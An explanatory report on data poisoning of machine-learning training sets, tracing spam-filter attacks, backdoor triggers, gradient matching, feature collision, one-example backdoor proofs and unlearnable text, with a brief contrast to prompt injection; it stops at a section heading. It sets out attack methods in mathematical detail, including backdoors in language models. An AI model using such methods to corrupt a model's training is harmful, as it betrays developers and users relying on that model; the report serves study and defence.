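# Data poisoning of machine-learning training sets, and how it differs from DNS cache poisoning

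## What is data poisoning?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. The attacker may add training examples, alter existing ones or change their labels. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classifies such attacks by what the attacker controls, which is some of the training data in data poisoning and the model's internal numbers in a related attack called model poisoning.

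DNS cache poisoning is an attack on the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of servers. The attacker inserts a false address into a lookup server's cache of recent answers, and the server returns it to everyone who looks up that name until the entry expires or an operator deletes it. Data poisoning corrupts what a model learns, and a poisoned model usually has no single entry to delete, because the damage is in the same numbers the model uses for its legitimate work.

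### How a model learns from examples

A spam filter makes a good example, since most people use one and since researchers worked out much of the subject on spam filters. Its *training set* is a collection of past emails, each with a *label*: spam, or "ham", the trade's word for legitimate mail. From these the filter derives a rule for emails that nobody has labelled yet. It first breaks each email into *tokens*, which here are roughly words. (In a language model a token is often only a fragment of a word.)

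The statistical filters of the early 2000s learned by counting. One of them was SpamBayes, a free program with more than 700,000 downloads by the time Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), showed how to poison it. Leaving out some smoothing, SpamBayes gives each token the score

score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the token and h the share of ham emails that do. A score near 1 marks a word typical of spam, a score near 0 a word typical of ham. For a new email the filter combines the scores of the most telling tokens into a verdict of spam, ham or unsure.

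Neural networks, the models behind today's image classifiers and chatbots, learn by adjustment instead. A network contains a great many numbers, its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*, which is high when the model's output on a training example is far from the right answer and low when it is close. For each parameter the training program works out how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. It then moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

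new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

This is a *gradient step*. Training repeats it many times, each time on a different small batch of examples. A poison example, meaning one that an attacker has planted or altered, changes the parameters through the same calculation as any other example.

Developers train large language models in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The text needs no labels, because the actual next token serves as the right answer. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant. It uses far fewer and more carefully chosen examples, including sample answers written by people and human comparisons between answers, along with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good output. Anyone can try to poison pretraining data by putting text on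 the web and hoping that a crawler collects it. Post-training data comes from narrower sources, although NIST points out that developers may gather it from large numbers of people, some of whom could be hostile.

### What the attacker can do, and wants to do

Security researchers begin with a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker can change, knows and wants. An attack's success rate means little without one. In the threat model used by Nelson and colleagues, the attacker can send emails that the victim's filter will later train on. The attacker controls the body of each email but not the headers, and the filter always trains on these emails as spam, a reasonable assumption because they are spam. The attacker may know the exact text of an email that the victim expects, or nothing beyond the victim's language. More generally, an attacker with full knowledge of the system is called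 *white-box*, one with almost none is *black-box*, and anything in between is *gray-box*.

Surveys such as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguish three aims an attacker may have, and a spam filter can illustrate all of them.

One purpose of data poisoning is to cause general damage, and this is called an *availability attack*. Nelson and colleagues sent their spam filter emails containing an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. Once the filter had trained on these as spam, it gave ordinary words higher spam scores and began to send legitimate mail to the spam folder. A user who then switches the filter off sees all the spam. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 such emails made the filter useless. The *poison rate*, or share of the training data that is poison, was therefore about 1%. The share is much larger when measured in tokens,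 because an email containing a dictionary is very long. At 2% of the messages, the poison already held seven times as many tokens as the whole original training set.

In a *targeted attack*, the attacker wants to cause one chosen error. Suppose a firm competing for a contract wants to stop the customer from seeing a rival's bid. It sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and sends the bid to the spam folder, while other mail arrives much as before. Nelson and colleagues simulated this attack for 20 different target emails, using 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000. Even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

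The remaining aim is a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular *trigger*. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a keyword in an email. The attacker gets messages containing an unusual word into the training set labelled as ham, then adds that word to spam to get it past the filter. The attacker in the 2008 experiments could not have done this, because all of that attacker's messages were labelled as spam.

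*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), a paper on defences, distinguishes targeted attacks from backdoors by what activates them. A targeted attack takes effect on a specific, unmodified input, like the rival's bid. A backdoor can work on many inputs, but only if the attacker can add the trigger to them. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later input.

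Poisoning that causes general damage is easier to detect than a targeted attack or a backdoor. Routine accuracy tests reveal general damage, often before anyone deploys the model, but they can miss the other two because accuracy on ordinary inputs stays roughly the same.

Older papers use "availability" differently. Nelson and colleagues also call the attack on the rival's bid an "availability" attack, because it blocks legitimate mail. Later writers mostly reserve the word for attacks that damage a model's overall performance, as this report does.

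### What data poisoning is not

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has modified so that a finished model gets it wrong, without changing the model. Researchers call this evasion. For example, a spammer might pad a message with innocent words to get it past a filter. The same message can later become a poison example if the recipient marks it as spam and the filter retrains on it, because the filter then treats the innocent words as stronger signs of spam.

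*Prompt injection* affects applications built around a language model. The model receives its operator's instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text, and NIST attributes the weakness to this lack of separate channels. For instance, an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, and a model that fetches the page while answering a question may follow that instruction. The attack does not change the model's parameters, and the page stops affecting the model once it is no longer in the input. The same page can be used for either attack, which probably explains some of the confusion. It is data poisoning if a developer trains a model on the page, and prompt injection if a trained model reads the page while in use. Some researchers also use the term "knowledge poisoning" for planting documents in a database that a model searches to answer questions. This is not data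 poisoning in the sense used here, because no training takes place.

*Label noise* is ordinary error in a training set, caused by tired annotators, unclear instructions or faulty automatic labelling. Every large dataset contains some, and it usually does little harm to the model. The SpamBayes formula helps explain why even a small amount of poison matters.

Deliberately chosen bad examples can shift a model more than the same number of random errors. Suppose a filter is trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham emails, and the word "invoice" occurs in 5 of the spam emails and 100 of the ham. The word's score is about 0.05, which strongly indicates ham. If a clerk mislabels 100 emails at random, 50 in each direction, about five ham emails containing "invoice" will be labelled spam, and the score will rise only to 0.09. If an attacker instead adds 100 spam emails that all contain "invoice", the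 score will rise to 0.49, and the word will no longer help the filter tell spam from ham. The clerk's errors affect many different words and partly cancel out, while the attacker's emails all push one score the same way. Well-chosen poison similarly makes gradient steps pull a model's parameters in one direction, rather than in the scattered directions that random wrong labels produce.

Models mostly cope with noise in their training data, but not always. Mistakes that follow a pattern teach the model a wrong rule, as when annotators habitually mark newsletters as spam, and a large network can memorise even random errors. A patterned mistake may do the same harm as deliberate poisoning, in which case the two differ only in intent.

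Deliberate poison can also be weak if its content is random. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) tried to dilute what a filter had learned about spam by flooding it with messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. He needed 341,700 of them, a hundred for every real spam email in his test, to lower the detection rate from 99.80% to just under 97%, which let 101 spam messages through. The experiment is not directly comparable to the dictionary attack, which had a different aim and put tens of thousands of words into each email, but it shows that volume alone achieves little when the attacker has not chosen the content well.

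### Where the idea came from

Spammers were using the word "poison" before researchers had settled its meaning. Around 2003, "Bayes poison" meant padding a message with harmless words to fool a Bayesian filter, the counting kind described above. Today that would count as evasion. John Graham-Cumming, who worked on the open-source filter POPFile, presented two such attacks at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. In one, he added random words, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, he sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a hidden remote image that reported back if the message had arrived. He then trained a second filter on the results to learn which words helped messages get through. This worked, but he judged it impractical, and users could stop it by switching off remote images. The attack was meant to find words that the filter already scored as innocent,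 so it was not poisoning in the modern sense.

In a March 2004 technical report, *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam emails and added 100 randomly drawn common English words to the body of each spam message, and two more to the subject line. They trained a Bayesian filter on the altered collection. Its precision, the proportion of messages classed as spam that really were spam, fell from 85% to 67%. With a version of the filter that ignored uninformative words, precision fell from 94% to 84%. The filter caught slightly more spam than before, but it also marked more legitimate mail as spam.

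The experiment assumed that every spam message is poisoned, and Stern and colleagues doubted that this could happen outside a laboratory. All the large spammers would have to cooperate, and any one of them could gain by sending unpoisoned spam, which was more likely to reach inboxes. Filters already trained on plenty of unpoisoned mail would also change only slowly.

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that derived signatures of computer worms from network traffic. But the 2004 report fits NIST's own definition of data poisoning, so the earlier date seems better. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning in general, also dates the start of the field to 2004, with the evasion of spam filters, rather than 2014, when doctored images that fool neural networks drew wide attention.

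By 2006 Graham-Cumming had reviewed the published attacks on Bayesian filters and concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable". That year Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley set out a general classification of attacks on learning systems, including attacks through the training data. The SpamBayes experiments of 2008 applied that classification. The spam researchers had chosen their poison words by intuition or from a word list. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues treated the choice as a mathematical problem of finding the training example that would most increase the loss of a trained support vector machine, a type of classifier. Backdoors came later, with an attack on image classifiers that NIST dates to 2017.

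## How can a few bad examples change a whole model?

A few poison examples can change a model when the clean examples do little to counteract them. If both affect the same parameter, every extra clean example weakens the poison, so the attacker has to supply a certain share of the training set. If the poison affects a parameter that the clean examples don't affect, a fixed number of poison examples may be enough, however large the training set is.

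### When clean data dilutes the poison

A crude spam filter might count only exclamation marks. It sets its threshold midway between the average counts for the legitimate and spam emails in its training set. If ten legitimate emails average 2 exclamation marks and ten spam emails average 8, the threshold is 5.

An attacker now adds two emails with 20 exclamation marks each, labelled as ham. The ham average rises to (10 × 2 + 2 × 20) / 12 = 5 and the threshold to (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5, so spam with six exclamation marks gets through. If the filter is trained on 100 emails of each kind, the same two poison examples raise the ham average only to about 2.35 and the threshold to about 5.18.

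To move the larger filter's threshold to 6.5, the attacker would need 20 such emails, ten times as many for ten times as much data, because the shift here depends on the poison rate. Two emails with 155 exclamation marks each would have the same effect, since a single extreme value can move an average by any amount, but they would be easy to spot.

### When clean data leaves the poison alone

*Logistic regression* is a standard method for sorting things into two classes. A filter of this kind multiplies each feature of an email by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability p that the email is ham:

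p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A positive score means ham and a negative one spam. Suppose a certain spam email has a score of −4, which gives it a 1.8% probability of being ham. The attacker picks a trigger word that appears in no clean email. The filter has a feature for this word, equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and the feature's weight starts at zero. After each training example, the gradient step changes that weight as follows:

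new weight = old weight + step size × (y − p) × feature

Here y is the label, 1 for ham and 0 for spam. The feature is 0 in every clean email, so clean emails do not change the weight. A poison example is the spam email with the trigger word added and a ham label, so y and the feature are both 1. With a step size of 0.5, the first poison example adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.018) ≈ 0.49 to the weight, which raises the score of the triggered email from −4 to −3.51. The second raises it to −3.02. The steps get smaller as the filter's error shrinks, but the score reaches −0.18 after nine poison examples and +0.10 after ten. The filter now accepts the email if it contains the trigger word and still rejects it otherwise.

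The result would be the same whether ten or ten million clean emails separated one poison example from the next. The ten poison examples could also be identical. Developers often go through a training set several times, and ten passes over a single poison email would have the same effect.

The calculation holds the other weights fixed and handles one email at a time. In real training, the poisoned emails also change the weights of ordinary words, and clean emails change them back. Most developers average the gradient over a batch. In a batch of 100, a single poisoned email moves the trigger weight only a hundredth as far, so the attack needs more passes over the data or more poisoned emails.

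*Weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is one of several other things that can weaken the attack. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.9995, then 1,000 clean emails between poison examples shrink the trigger weight by about 39%. The trigger weight levels off at around 1.2, but the attack needs it to reach 4. With weight decay, the amount of clean data therefore matters again. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) argues for penalties of this general kind even against an attacker who knows everything about the system, provided the developer has a small set of trusted data for choosing the penalty's strength.

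The attack is also weaker if the trigger shares features with clean data. If the trigger word sometimes appears in ordinary spam, each of those emails lowers the word's weight. Large neural networks use the same parameters for many different inputs, so a trigger rarely has its own parameter, and the zero gradient in the example is an idealisation.

Further training on emails without the trigger word would not remove the backdoor from this filter, because those emails produce no gradient for the word's weight. The training would need to include the trigger with correct labels, or use weight decay. In a neural network, later training can also disturb a backdoor by changing parameters that the backdoor shares with ordinary tasks.

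### The attacker's optimisation problem

In these examples it was easy to guess what poison to use. For a real model it usually is not, and researchers describe the search for the best poison as a two-level, or *bilevel*, optimisation problem:

choose P from S to maximise A(θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D + P)

D is the clean training data and P is the poison. S contains every set of poison the attacker could plant, for example every set of up to 100 slightly altered images. θ stands for the model's parameters, and L(θ; D + P) is the average training loss over the clean and poisoned data together. The developer solves the inner problem, minimising this loss, by training the model, which gives the parameters θ*. A(θ*) measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal, and the attacker solves the outer problem by choosing P.

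The choice of A determines the kind of attack. *Wild Patterns* defines A for an availability attack as the trained model's loss on clean data that the attacker has set aside. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a low loss on the target, measured against the wrong label, so A is the negative of that loss. In a backdoor attack, A is the same negative loss computed over many inputs that contain the trigger. S can vary too. In a test problem in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker cannot invent examples but can shift the numerical labels of real ones, within a limit on the total change.

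The problem is hard because the poison affects A only through the trained parameters θ*, so the attacker must complete a full training run to test each candidate set of poison. To improve the poison systematically, the attacker also needs to know how θ* would respond to a small change in each poison example, which means calculating gradients through the entire training run.

For simple models, the attacker can replace the inner problem with an equation that links θ* to P, because the gradient of the training loss is zero at its minimum. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early attacks worked only when the inner problem had an exact solution, and Mei and Zhu proved in 2015 that in such cases the bilevel approach finds the best possible attack on some simple models. The problems researchers solve this way can still be tiny. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite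 Lower-Level Problem* uses one with 100 training points.

A deep network's training loss has no single minimum, so an attacker can't write an equation for where training will end. The result depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. Some attackers approximate it by calculating gradients through only a few training steps. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one such attack, which used 24 models to make the poison more reliable, took as much computation as 8,893 passes over the training set.

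Exact gradients have since become easier to compute. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that saves only some of the intermediate states of a training run and recomputes the rest when needed. For a run of 1,000 steps, it can compute each gradient with a few dozen saved states and about as much computation as four training runs. By poisoning 2.5% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the researchers reduced a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. But the method needs deterministic training, and ordinary training routines often gave infinite or useless gradients until the researchers redesigned them. An attacker would not normally have that much control over a developer's training.

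### Influence functions

*Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of one training example without retraining the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. For a poison example added to n clean ones, the estimate is

change in target loss ≈ −(1/n) × g_target · H⁻¹ g_poison

The target loss is the loss on the attacker's chosen input, measured against the label the attacker wants, so the attacker wants it to fall. The vectors g_target and g_poison are the gradients of the loss on the target and on the poison example. The *Hessian* H is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction around the current parameters, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

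The factor 1/n represents dilution. H⁻¹ can offset it, because it is large in directions where the loss on the clean examples has little curvature, meaning that a change to the model barely raises that loss. In the exclamation-mark filter, every ham email adds curvature in the direction of the ham average, so the effect of one poison example shrinks as 1/n. In the trigger-word filter, no clean email adds curvature in the direction of the trigger weight, so H has no inverse and the formula breaks down. Weight decay adds some curvature in every direction, which restores both the formula and the dilution.

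The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, a model trained to that minimum, and a small change in the data. Some of these assumptions don't hold for neural networks, but the estimates can still be useful. In a small image network that had not finished training, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual effects of removing individual examples.

They also used the method to attack a classifier trained on 1,800 images to distinguish dogs from fish. By altering one training image, they could flip the classification of 57% of the 591 test images the model had got right. With two altered images they could flip 77%, and with ten, all but one.

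Koh and Liang got these figures by designing separate poison for each test image and retraining only the last layer of the network. Their changes to the training images were smaller than the rounding in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the images in that format would have erased the poison. The attack worked by pushing training images in directions where the clean images varied little, and they expected it to become harder with more training data.

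### Gradient matching

*Gradient matching* replaces the two-level problem with a simpler aim, which is to make the poison's gradient point the same way as the gradient the attacker would like to use. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph of an otter as a dog. The obvious poison is that photograph with the label "dog", but a person checking the data would notice it. Geiping and colleagues instead alter some real photographs of dogs very slightly and leave their correct labels in place. They choose the changes so as to minimise

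mismatch = 1 − cos(angle between g_target and the sum of the poison gradients)

The mismatch is 0 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The attacker starts with a model trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed. A program then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of the chosen dog photographs to reduce the mismatch, within a limit on how much each pixel may change. When the developer later trains a new model on these photographs, the gradient steps that train it to recognize dogs also train it to classify the otter as a dog.

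Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay sufficiently aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step the developer takes also lowers the attacker's loss. Alignment throughout training is a strong assumption, since the attacker matches the gradients at only one setting of the parameters. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas with clean data it was consistently negative.

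The method also takes little computing time. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet, a set of more than a million images, in less than four hours on a graphics processor. They estimated that the older 24-model attack would take over 500 days. With a poison rate of 0.05%, a network trained from scratch made the chosen error 80% of the time. The attack depends on knowing what kind of network the developer will use. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark, poison designed for one type of network succeeded in 45% of trials against that type but only 8% against another.

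### A proof that one poison example can be enough

Earlier proofs about backdoors assumed that the attacker either knew the clean training data exactly or could plant a large amount of poison. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poison example can implant a backdoor, even if the attacker has not seen any of the clean examples.

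The attacker picks a random direction in the space of possible inputs and places one poison example of length r in that direction, with the label the attacker wants. If inputs have many features, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to all the clean examples, so they have little effect on what the model learns there. For a linear classifier trained with a standard loss called hinge loss, the attack works with high probability if

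r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here n is the number of training examples, R is the greatest length of any clean example, and τ is the largest absolute cosine between the poison direction and a clean example. C is the weight that training gives to fitting the data relative to keeping the parameters small. The poison example raises its own score in proportion to r², while each of the n clean examples can lower that score by at most an amount proportional to τRr. If r is large enough, the poison example's effect outweighs the combined effect of the clean examples.

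The trigger is a multiple of the poison example, and the attacker can add it to any input. Suppose the model scores every clean input at −B or higher. The poison example scores at least 1, so adding B copies of it raises any clean input's score to at least zero, and the model assigns the attacker's label.

Clean data still affects how large the poison must be, but not how many poison examples are needed. With n = 1,000, R = 1, τ = 0.1 and C = 1, the poison example has to be about 100 times as long as the longest clean example. The attacker makes up for dilution by using an extreme example, as with the emails containing 155 exclamation marks. If the attacker knows of a direction that the clean data does not use, such as a pixel that is always black, then τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which does not depend on n. This is the trigger-word case again, and here the poisoned linear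 model gives exactly the same predictions on clean data as an unpoisoned one, so no accuracy test on clean data could reveal the backdoor.

The bound holds for a fixed C. Averaging the loss over all n examples while keeping the penalty on large parameters constant effectively divides C by n, so the necessary length grows with √n even in an unused direction.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows R, n, C, B and the training method. Similar results hold for linear regression, where the attacker must also be able to query the trained model, and for neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The August 2026 version covers networks with two or more layers, but under much stricter conditions. The networks must be very wide and have no bias terms (the constants that most networks add at each layer). Their parameters must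 stay close to their random starting values, training must proceed in infinitely small steps, and the attacker must know how quickly the output changes near the poison example. The theorem does not cover the transformers behind today's language models.

Peinemann and colleagues ran experiments on seven datasets, including spam, phishing sites and images. In the classification tasks, one poison example was enough to make the model assign the attacker's label to every test input containing the trigger. For CIFAR-10, that was one example among about 50,000, and accuracy on clean data fell modestly at most. The poison could often be much smaller than the worst-case bound. For the spam data and CIFAR-10, it was no longer than the longest clean example, though the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times that length. The researchers did not study whether a filter for unusual examples would catch the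 attack, and in many cases it might.

### How general damage grows with the poison rate

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything, and here the question is how fast the damage grows. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study the effect on a language model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text (lower is better). They define the damage as

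Δ(ε) = perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1

where ε is the poison rate in tokens and both perplexities are for clean text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, using poison that consisted of chat exchanges in which a fixed trigger led to gibberish or an answer in French. The damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ K × ε^a, where K is a constant. The exponent a was generally not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

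Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. A small amount of poison, ε, should shift the model's parameters in proportion to ε. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, this shift should increase the loss only in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the loss varies smoothly and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum. A fractional exponent therefore needs another explanation, and they propose one involving data with rare but very large values.

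This case has an exact solution for a form of linear regression. Each example affects just one of the model's P parameters, and the probability that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so extreme values are more common when q is smaller. The learner clips large values at a ceiling. A higher ceiling preserves more of the information in rare clean examples but gives poison more influence. The theory assumes the learner sets the ceiling at the best level for the actual poison rate. The poisoned examples have false numerical labels, which become more extreme as the ceiling rises.

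With D training examples, the result depends on the ratio P/D, even when both numbers are very large:

| Setting | Exponent a | Value if q = 2 | Damage after cutting poison to 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss, no extreme values | 2 | 2 | 1/10,000 |
| Many examples per parameter | 2 − 2/q | 1 | 1/100 |
| Few examples per parameter | q/(q + 2) | 1/2 | 1/10 |

Clean data dilutes the poison in every parameter when there are many examples per parameter. When there are few, most parameters receive no poison, but the rest have too little clean data to correct the error. Reducing the poison rate then mainly reduces how many parameters are affected, and the damage to each one remains large. For q above about 1.24, a small poison rate does more harm when data is scarce than when it is plentiful. For q below that value, it does less.

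Extending this regression result to language models is conjecture. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a limited time acts like the ceiling, because the model has not yet learned much in directions where the loss is nearly flat. This relies on a simplified picture of late training and on a particular distribution of curvatures, which they checked in one model of 168 million parameters. They warn that the power law may not extend to very small poison rates, and their own rates were higher than those in most backdoor research. They also measured only how well the model predicted clean text, so their exponents do not predict how much poison a backdoor needs. Later experiments addressed that question using as few as 250 poisoned documents.

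## What kinds of poisoning attack have been studied?

Poisoning attacks differ in their aim and in what the attacker can change. The aim may be to damage the model generally, cause a chosen error or plant a backdoor. Someone who has infiltrated a labelling team can relabel examples without changing their contents. Someone who posts pictures online controls the contents but not the labels. A spammer can only add examples to the training set.

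An attack is much easier if the attacker controls the labels, but a reviewer may notice false labels. Much of the research therefore concerns *clean-label* attacks, in which every poison example has a label that looks correct to a human. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes fits this definition, although the term comes from later work on images.

### General damage

The simplest way to damage a model is *label flipping*, giving some training examples the wrong label. Early research on it concentrated on support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. Training examples well on the correct side of the gap don't affect the boundary, but a falsely labelled example deep inside the other class does, because training tends to move the boundary towards it.

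Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, started from a flipped label and then improved the example's contents as well:

1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the support vector machine with this example included, and measure its loss on separate validation data.
3. Calculate how a small change to the example's contents would alter that loss, and move the contents slightly in the direction that raises it most.
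4. Retrain, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they describe, a single poison example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. For the 7 and 1 pair, the example began as a 7 labelled "1", and the attack gradually straightened its lower stroke until it looked more like a 1. Each run began with an ordinary flipped label, and the optimised image did considerably more harm than the flip alone.

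The poison rate was about 1%, but the results varied a lot from run to run because there were so few training images. The attacker also knew the whole training set. Biggio and colleagues considered this generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

An attacker who can't edit the contents of training examples can still choose which labels to flip. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Xiao and Eckert treat this choice as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the flips that cause the most classification errors.

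The dictionary attack is the standard case of poisoning in which the attacker can only add training examples. Chung and Mok described another attack, which they called an "allergy attack", on Autograph, a security program that learned to recognise malicious network traffic and kept updating itself. They showed that an attacker could make Autograph learn signatures that matched harmless traffic.

Researchers have studied general damage less in neural networks. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues reduced test accuracy by 11% by altering 3% of the training set, even against strong defences. The metagradient attack from the previous section did somewhat more damage with 2.5%, but against an undefended model.

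### Unlearnable examples

Some people have a legitimate reason to damage a model. A writer or photographer may want the public to see their work without anyone training on it. *Unlearnable examples* are data that the owner alters before publication so that a model trained on them performs badly. Huang and colleagues introduced them for images in 2021.

The original method reverses the usual logic of poisoning. Instead of making the training loss high, the owner makes it very low:

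minimise over θ the average of [ minimum over ηᵢ of loss(xᵢ with change ηᵢ, yᵢ; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ is an example with label yᵢ, and ηᵢ is a small change that the owner may make to it. The owner alternates between training a model and adjusting the changes, so that both reduce the loss. This produces a shortcut, such as a faint pattern shared by all the pictures of cats. A model trained on these pictures can get the right answer from the pattern, so training does little to teach it what cats look like. It then fails on ordinary pictures of cats, which don't contain the pattern.

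Early versions for text replaced or inserted words so that particular words appeared with particular classes. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that this has little effect on large language models. Developers usually fine-tune these models to produce open-ended answers, which have no class labels to pair words with. Pretraining also gives the models so much knowledge that a low training loss need not mean poor performance afterwards.

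TextCloak directly measures how much its rewritten text damages a model trained on it. A language model rewrites a batch of questions in four ways and leaves the answers unchanged. TextCloak then fine-tunes a separate copy of a second model on each version and tests it on clean data. Reinforcement learning rewards the rewriting model for versions that cause more errors, and penalises it for changing the meaning or producing unnatural text. After this training, the rewriting model can protect a new text with a single rewrite.

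Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with Qwen3-8B, a model of about eight billion parameters. The model averaged 58.3% without fine-tuning, 69.4% after fine-tuning on the original data, and 51.7% after fine-tuning on the rewritten data. None of the earlier methods they tried lowered the average by as much as three points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the score was 37.7% instead of 91.9%, but on mathematics problems it was only four points lower.

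Data owners can poison everything they publish, so the poison rate may reach 100% if a developer trains only on their data. In a test with 1,000 examples, rewriting only 20% of them reduced the score on ARC-Challenge from 91.7% to 49.2%.

Some results on other models call for caution. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, TextCloak reduced the model's score from 74.2% to 59.7%, but adding five random tokens to the end of each example reduced it to 51.2%. Part of the damage in such tests may come from a fragile fine-tuning procedure, which a determined developer could change. The text's owner can't respond to that change because the text is already public. Nightshade, a tool that artists use to alter their pictures, belongs to the same family but is meant to teach image generators false associations.

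### Chosen errors with correct labels

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack now known as *feature collision*. The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the last layer assigns a class from these features alone. The attack exploits the fact that two pictures can look completely different to a person and still have almost the same features.

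Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a certain photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, the base b, and computes the poison image p:

p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The function f gives the features of an image. The first term is small if the poison has the same features as the fish, and the second is small if its pixels are close to those of the dog. β sets the balance between the two terms. The program alternates between a step that moves the poison's features towards those of the fish and a step that pulls its pixels back towards those of the dog.

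The attacker then posts the picture online. A labeller who finds it sees a dog and labels it as one. Training adjusts the model's last layer to classify the poison's features as a dog's. Because the fish has nearly identical features, the model classifies it as a dog too.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this attack on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish. They added one poison image to 1,800 clean ones, a poison rate of about 0.06%. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, compared with a 57% success rate for Koh and Liang's earlier attack on the same task. Average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

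The 100% success rate was due partly to the task, not only to the attack. The last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues note that such a rate is not generally possible when developers reuse a pretrained network.

When the developer retrains all the layers, one poison image is not enough. The early layers change until the poison no longer has the same features as the target, and the last layer's boundary hardly moves. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used about 50 poison images made from different base pictures. They also blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity, so that the network could not easily separate the poison images from the target.

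Fifty poison images in CIFAR-10, or 0.1% of the training set, made a neural network classify a chosen picture of a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. For aeroplanes classified as frogs, the success rate was 53% for randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% for those the network classified with the least confidence. The network was small, with an accuracy of only 74.5%, and it started from parameters trained on clean data.

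Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the network, because other networks compute different features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes it as reliable when the attacker has that knowledge, and proposes an alternative for when the attacker does not. The attacker surrounds the target with several poison images in feature space, rather than placing each one on top of it, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. If a linear last layer puts all the poison images in one class, it must put the target there too. The attacker computes the poison images on several networks at once, hoping they will also work on an unseen one.

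Gradient matching, described in the previous section, does not require the early layers to stay nearly fixed. Geiping and colleagues compared it with feature collision on the same kind of network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials and feature collision in about 1%.

The attack still had to work despite *data augmentation*, which means randomly shifting, cropping or flipping pictures during training. In one experiment, augmentation reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%. Geiping and colleagues then applied the same kinds of random change while computing the poison, and success rose to about 91%. It is fairly typical in this field for a routine part of training to weaken an attack unintentionally, and for researchers to then account for it in the next version.

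### Attacks on a subpopulation

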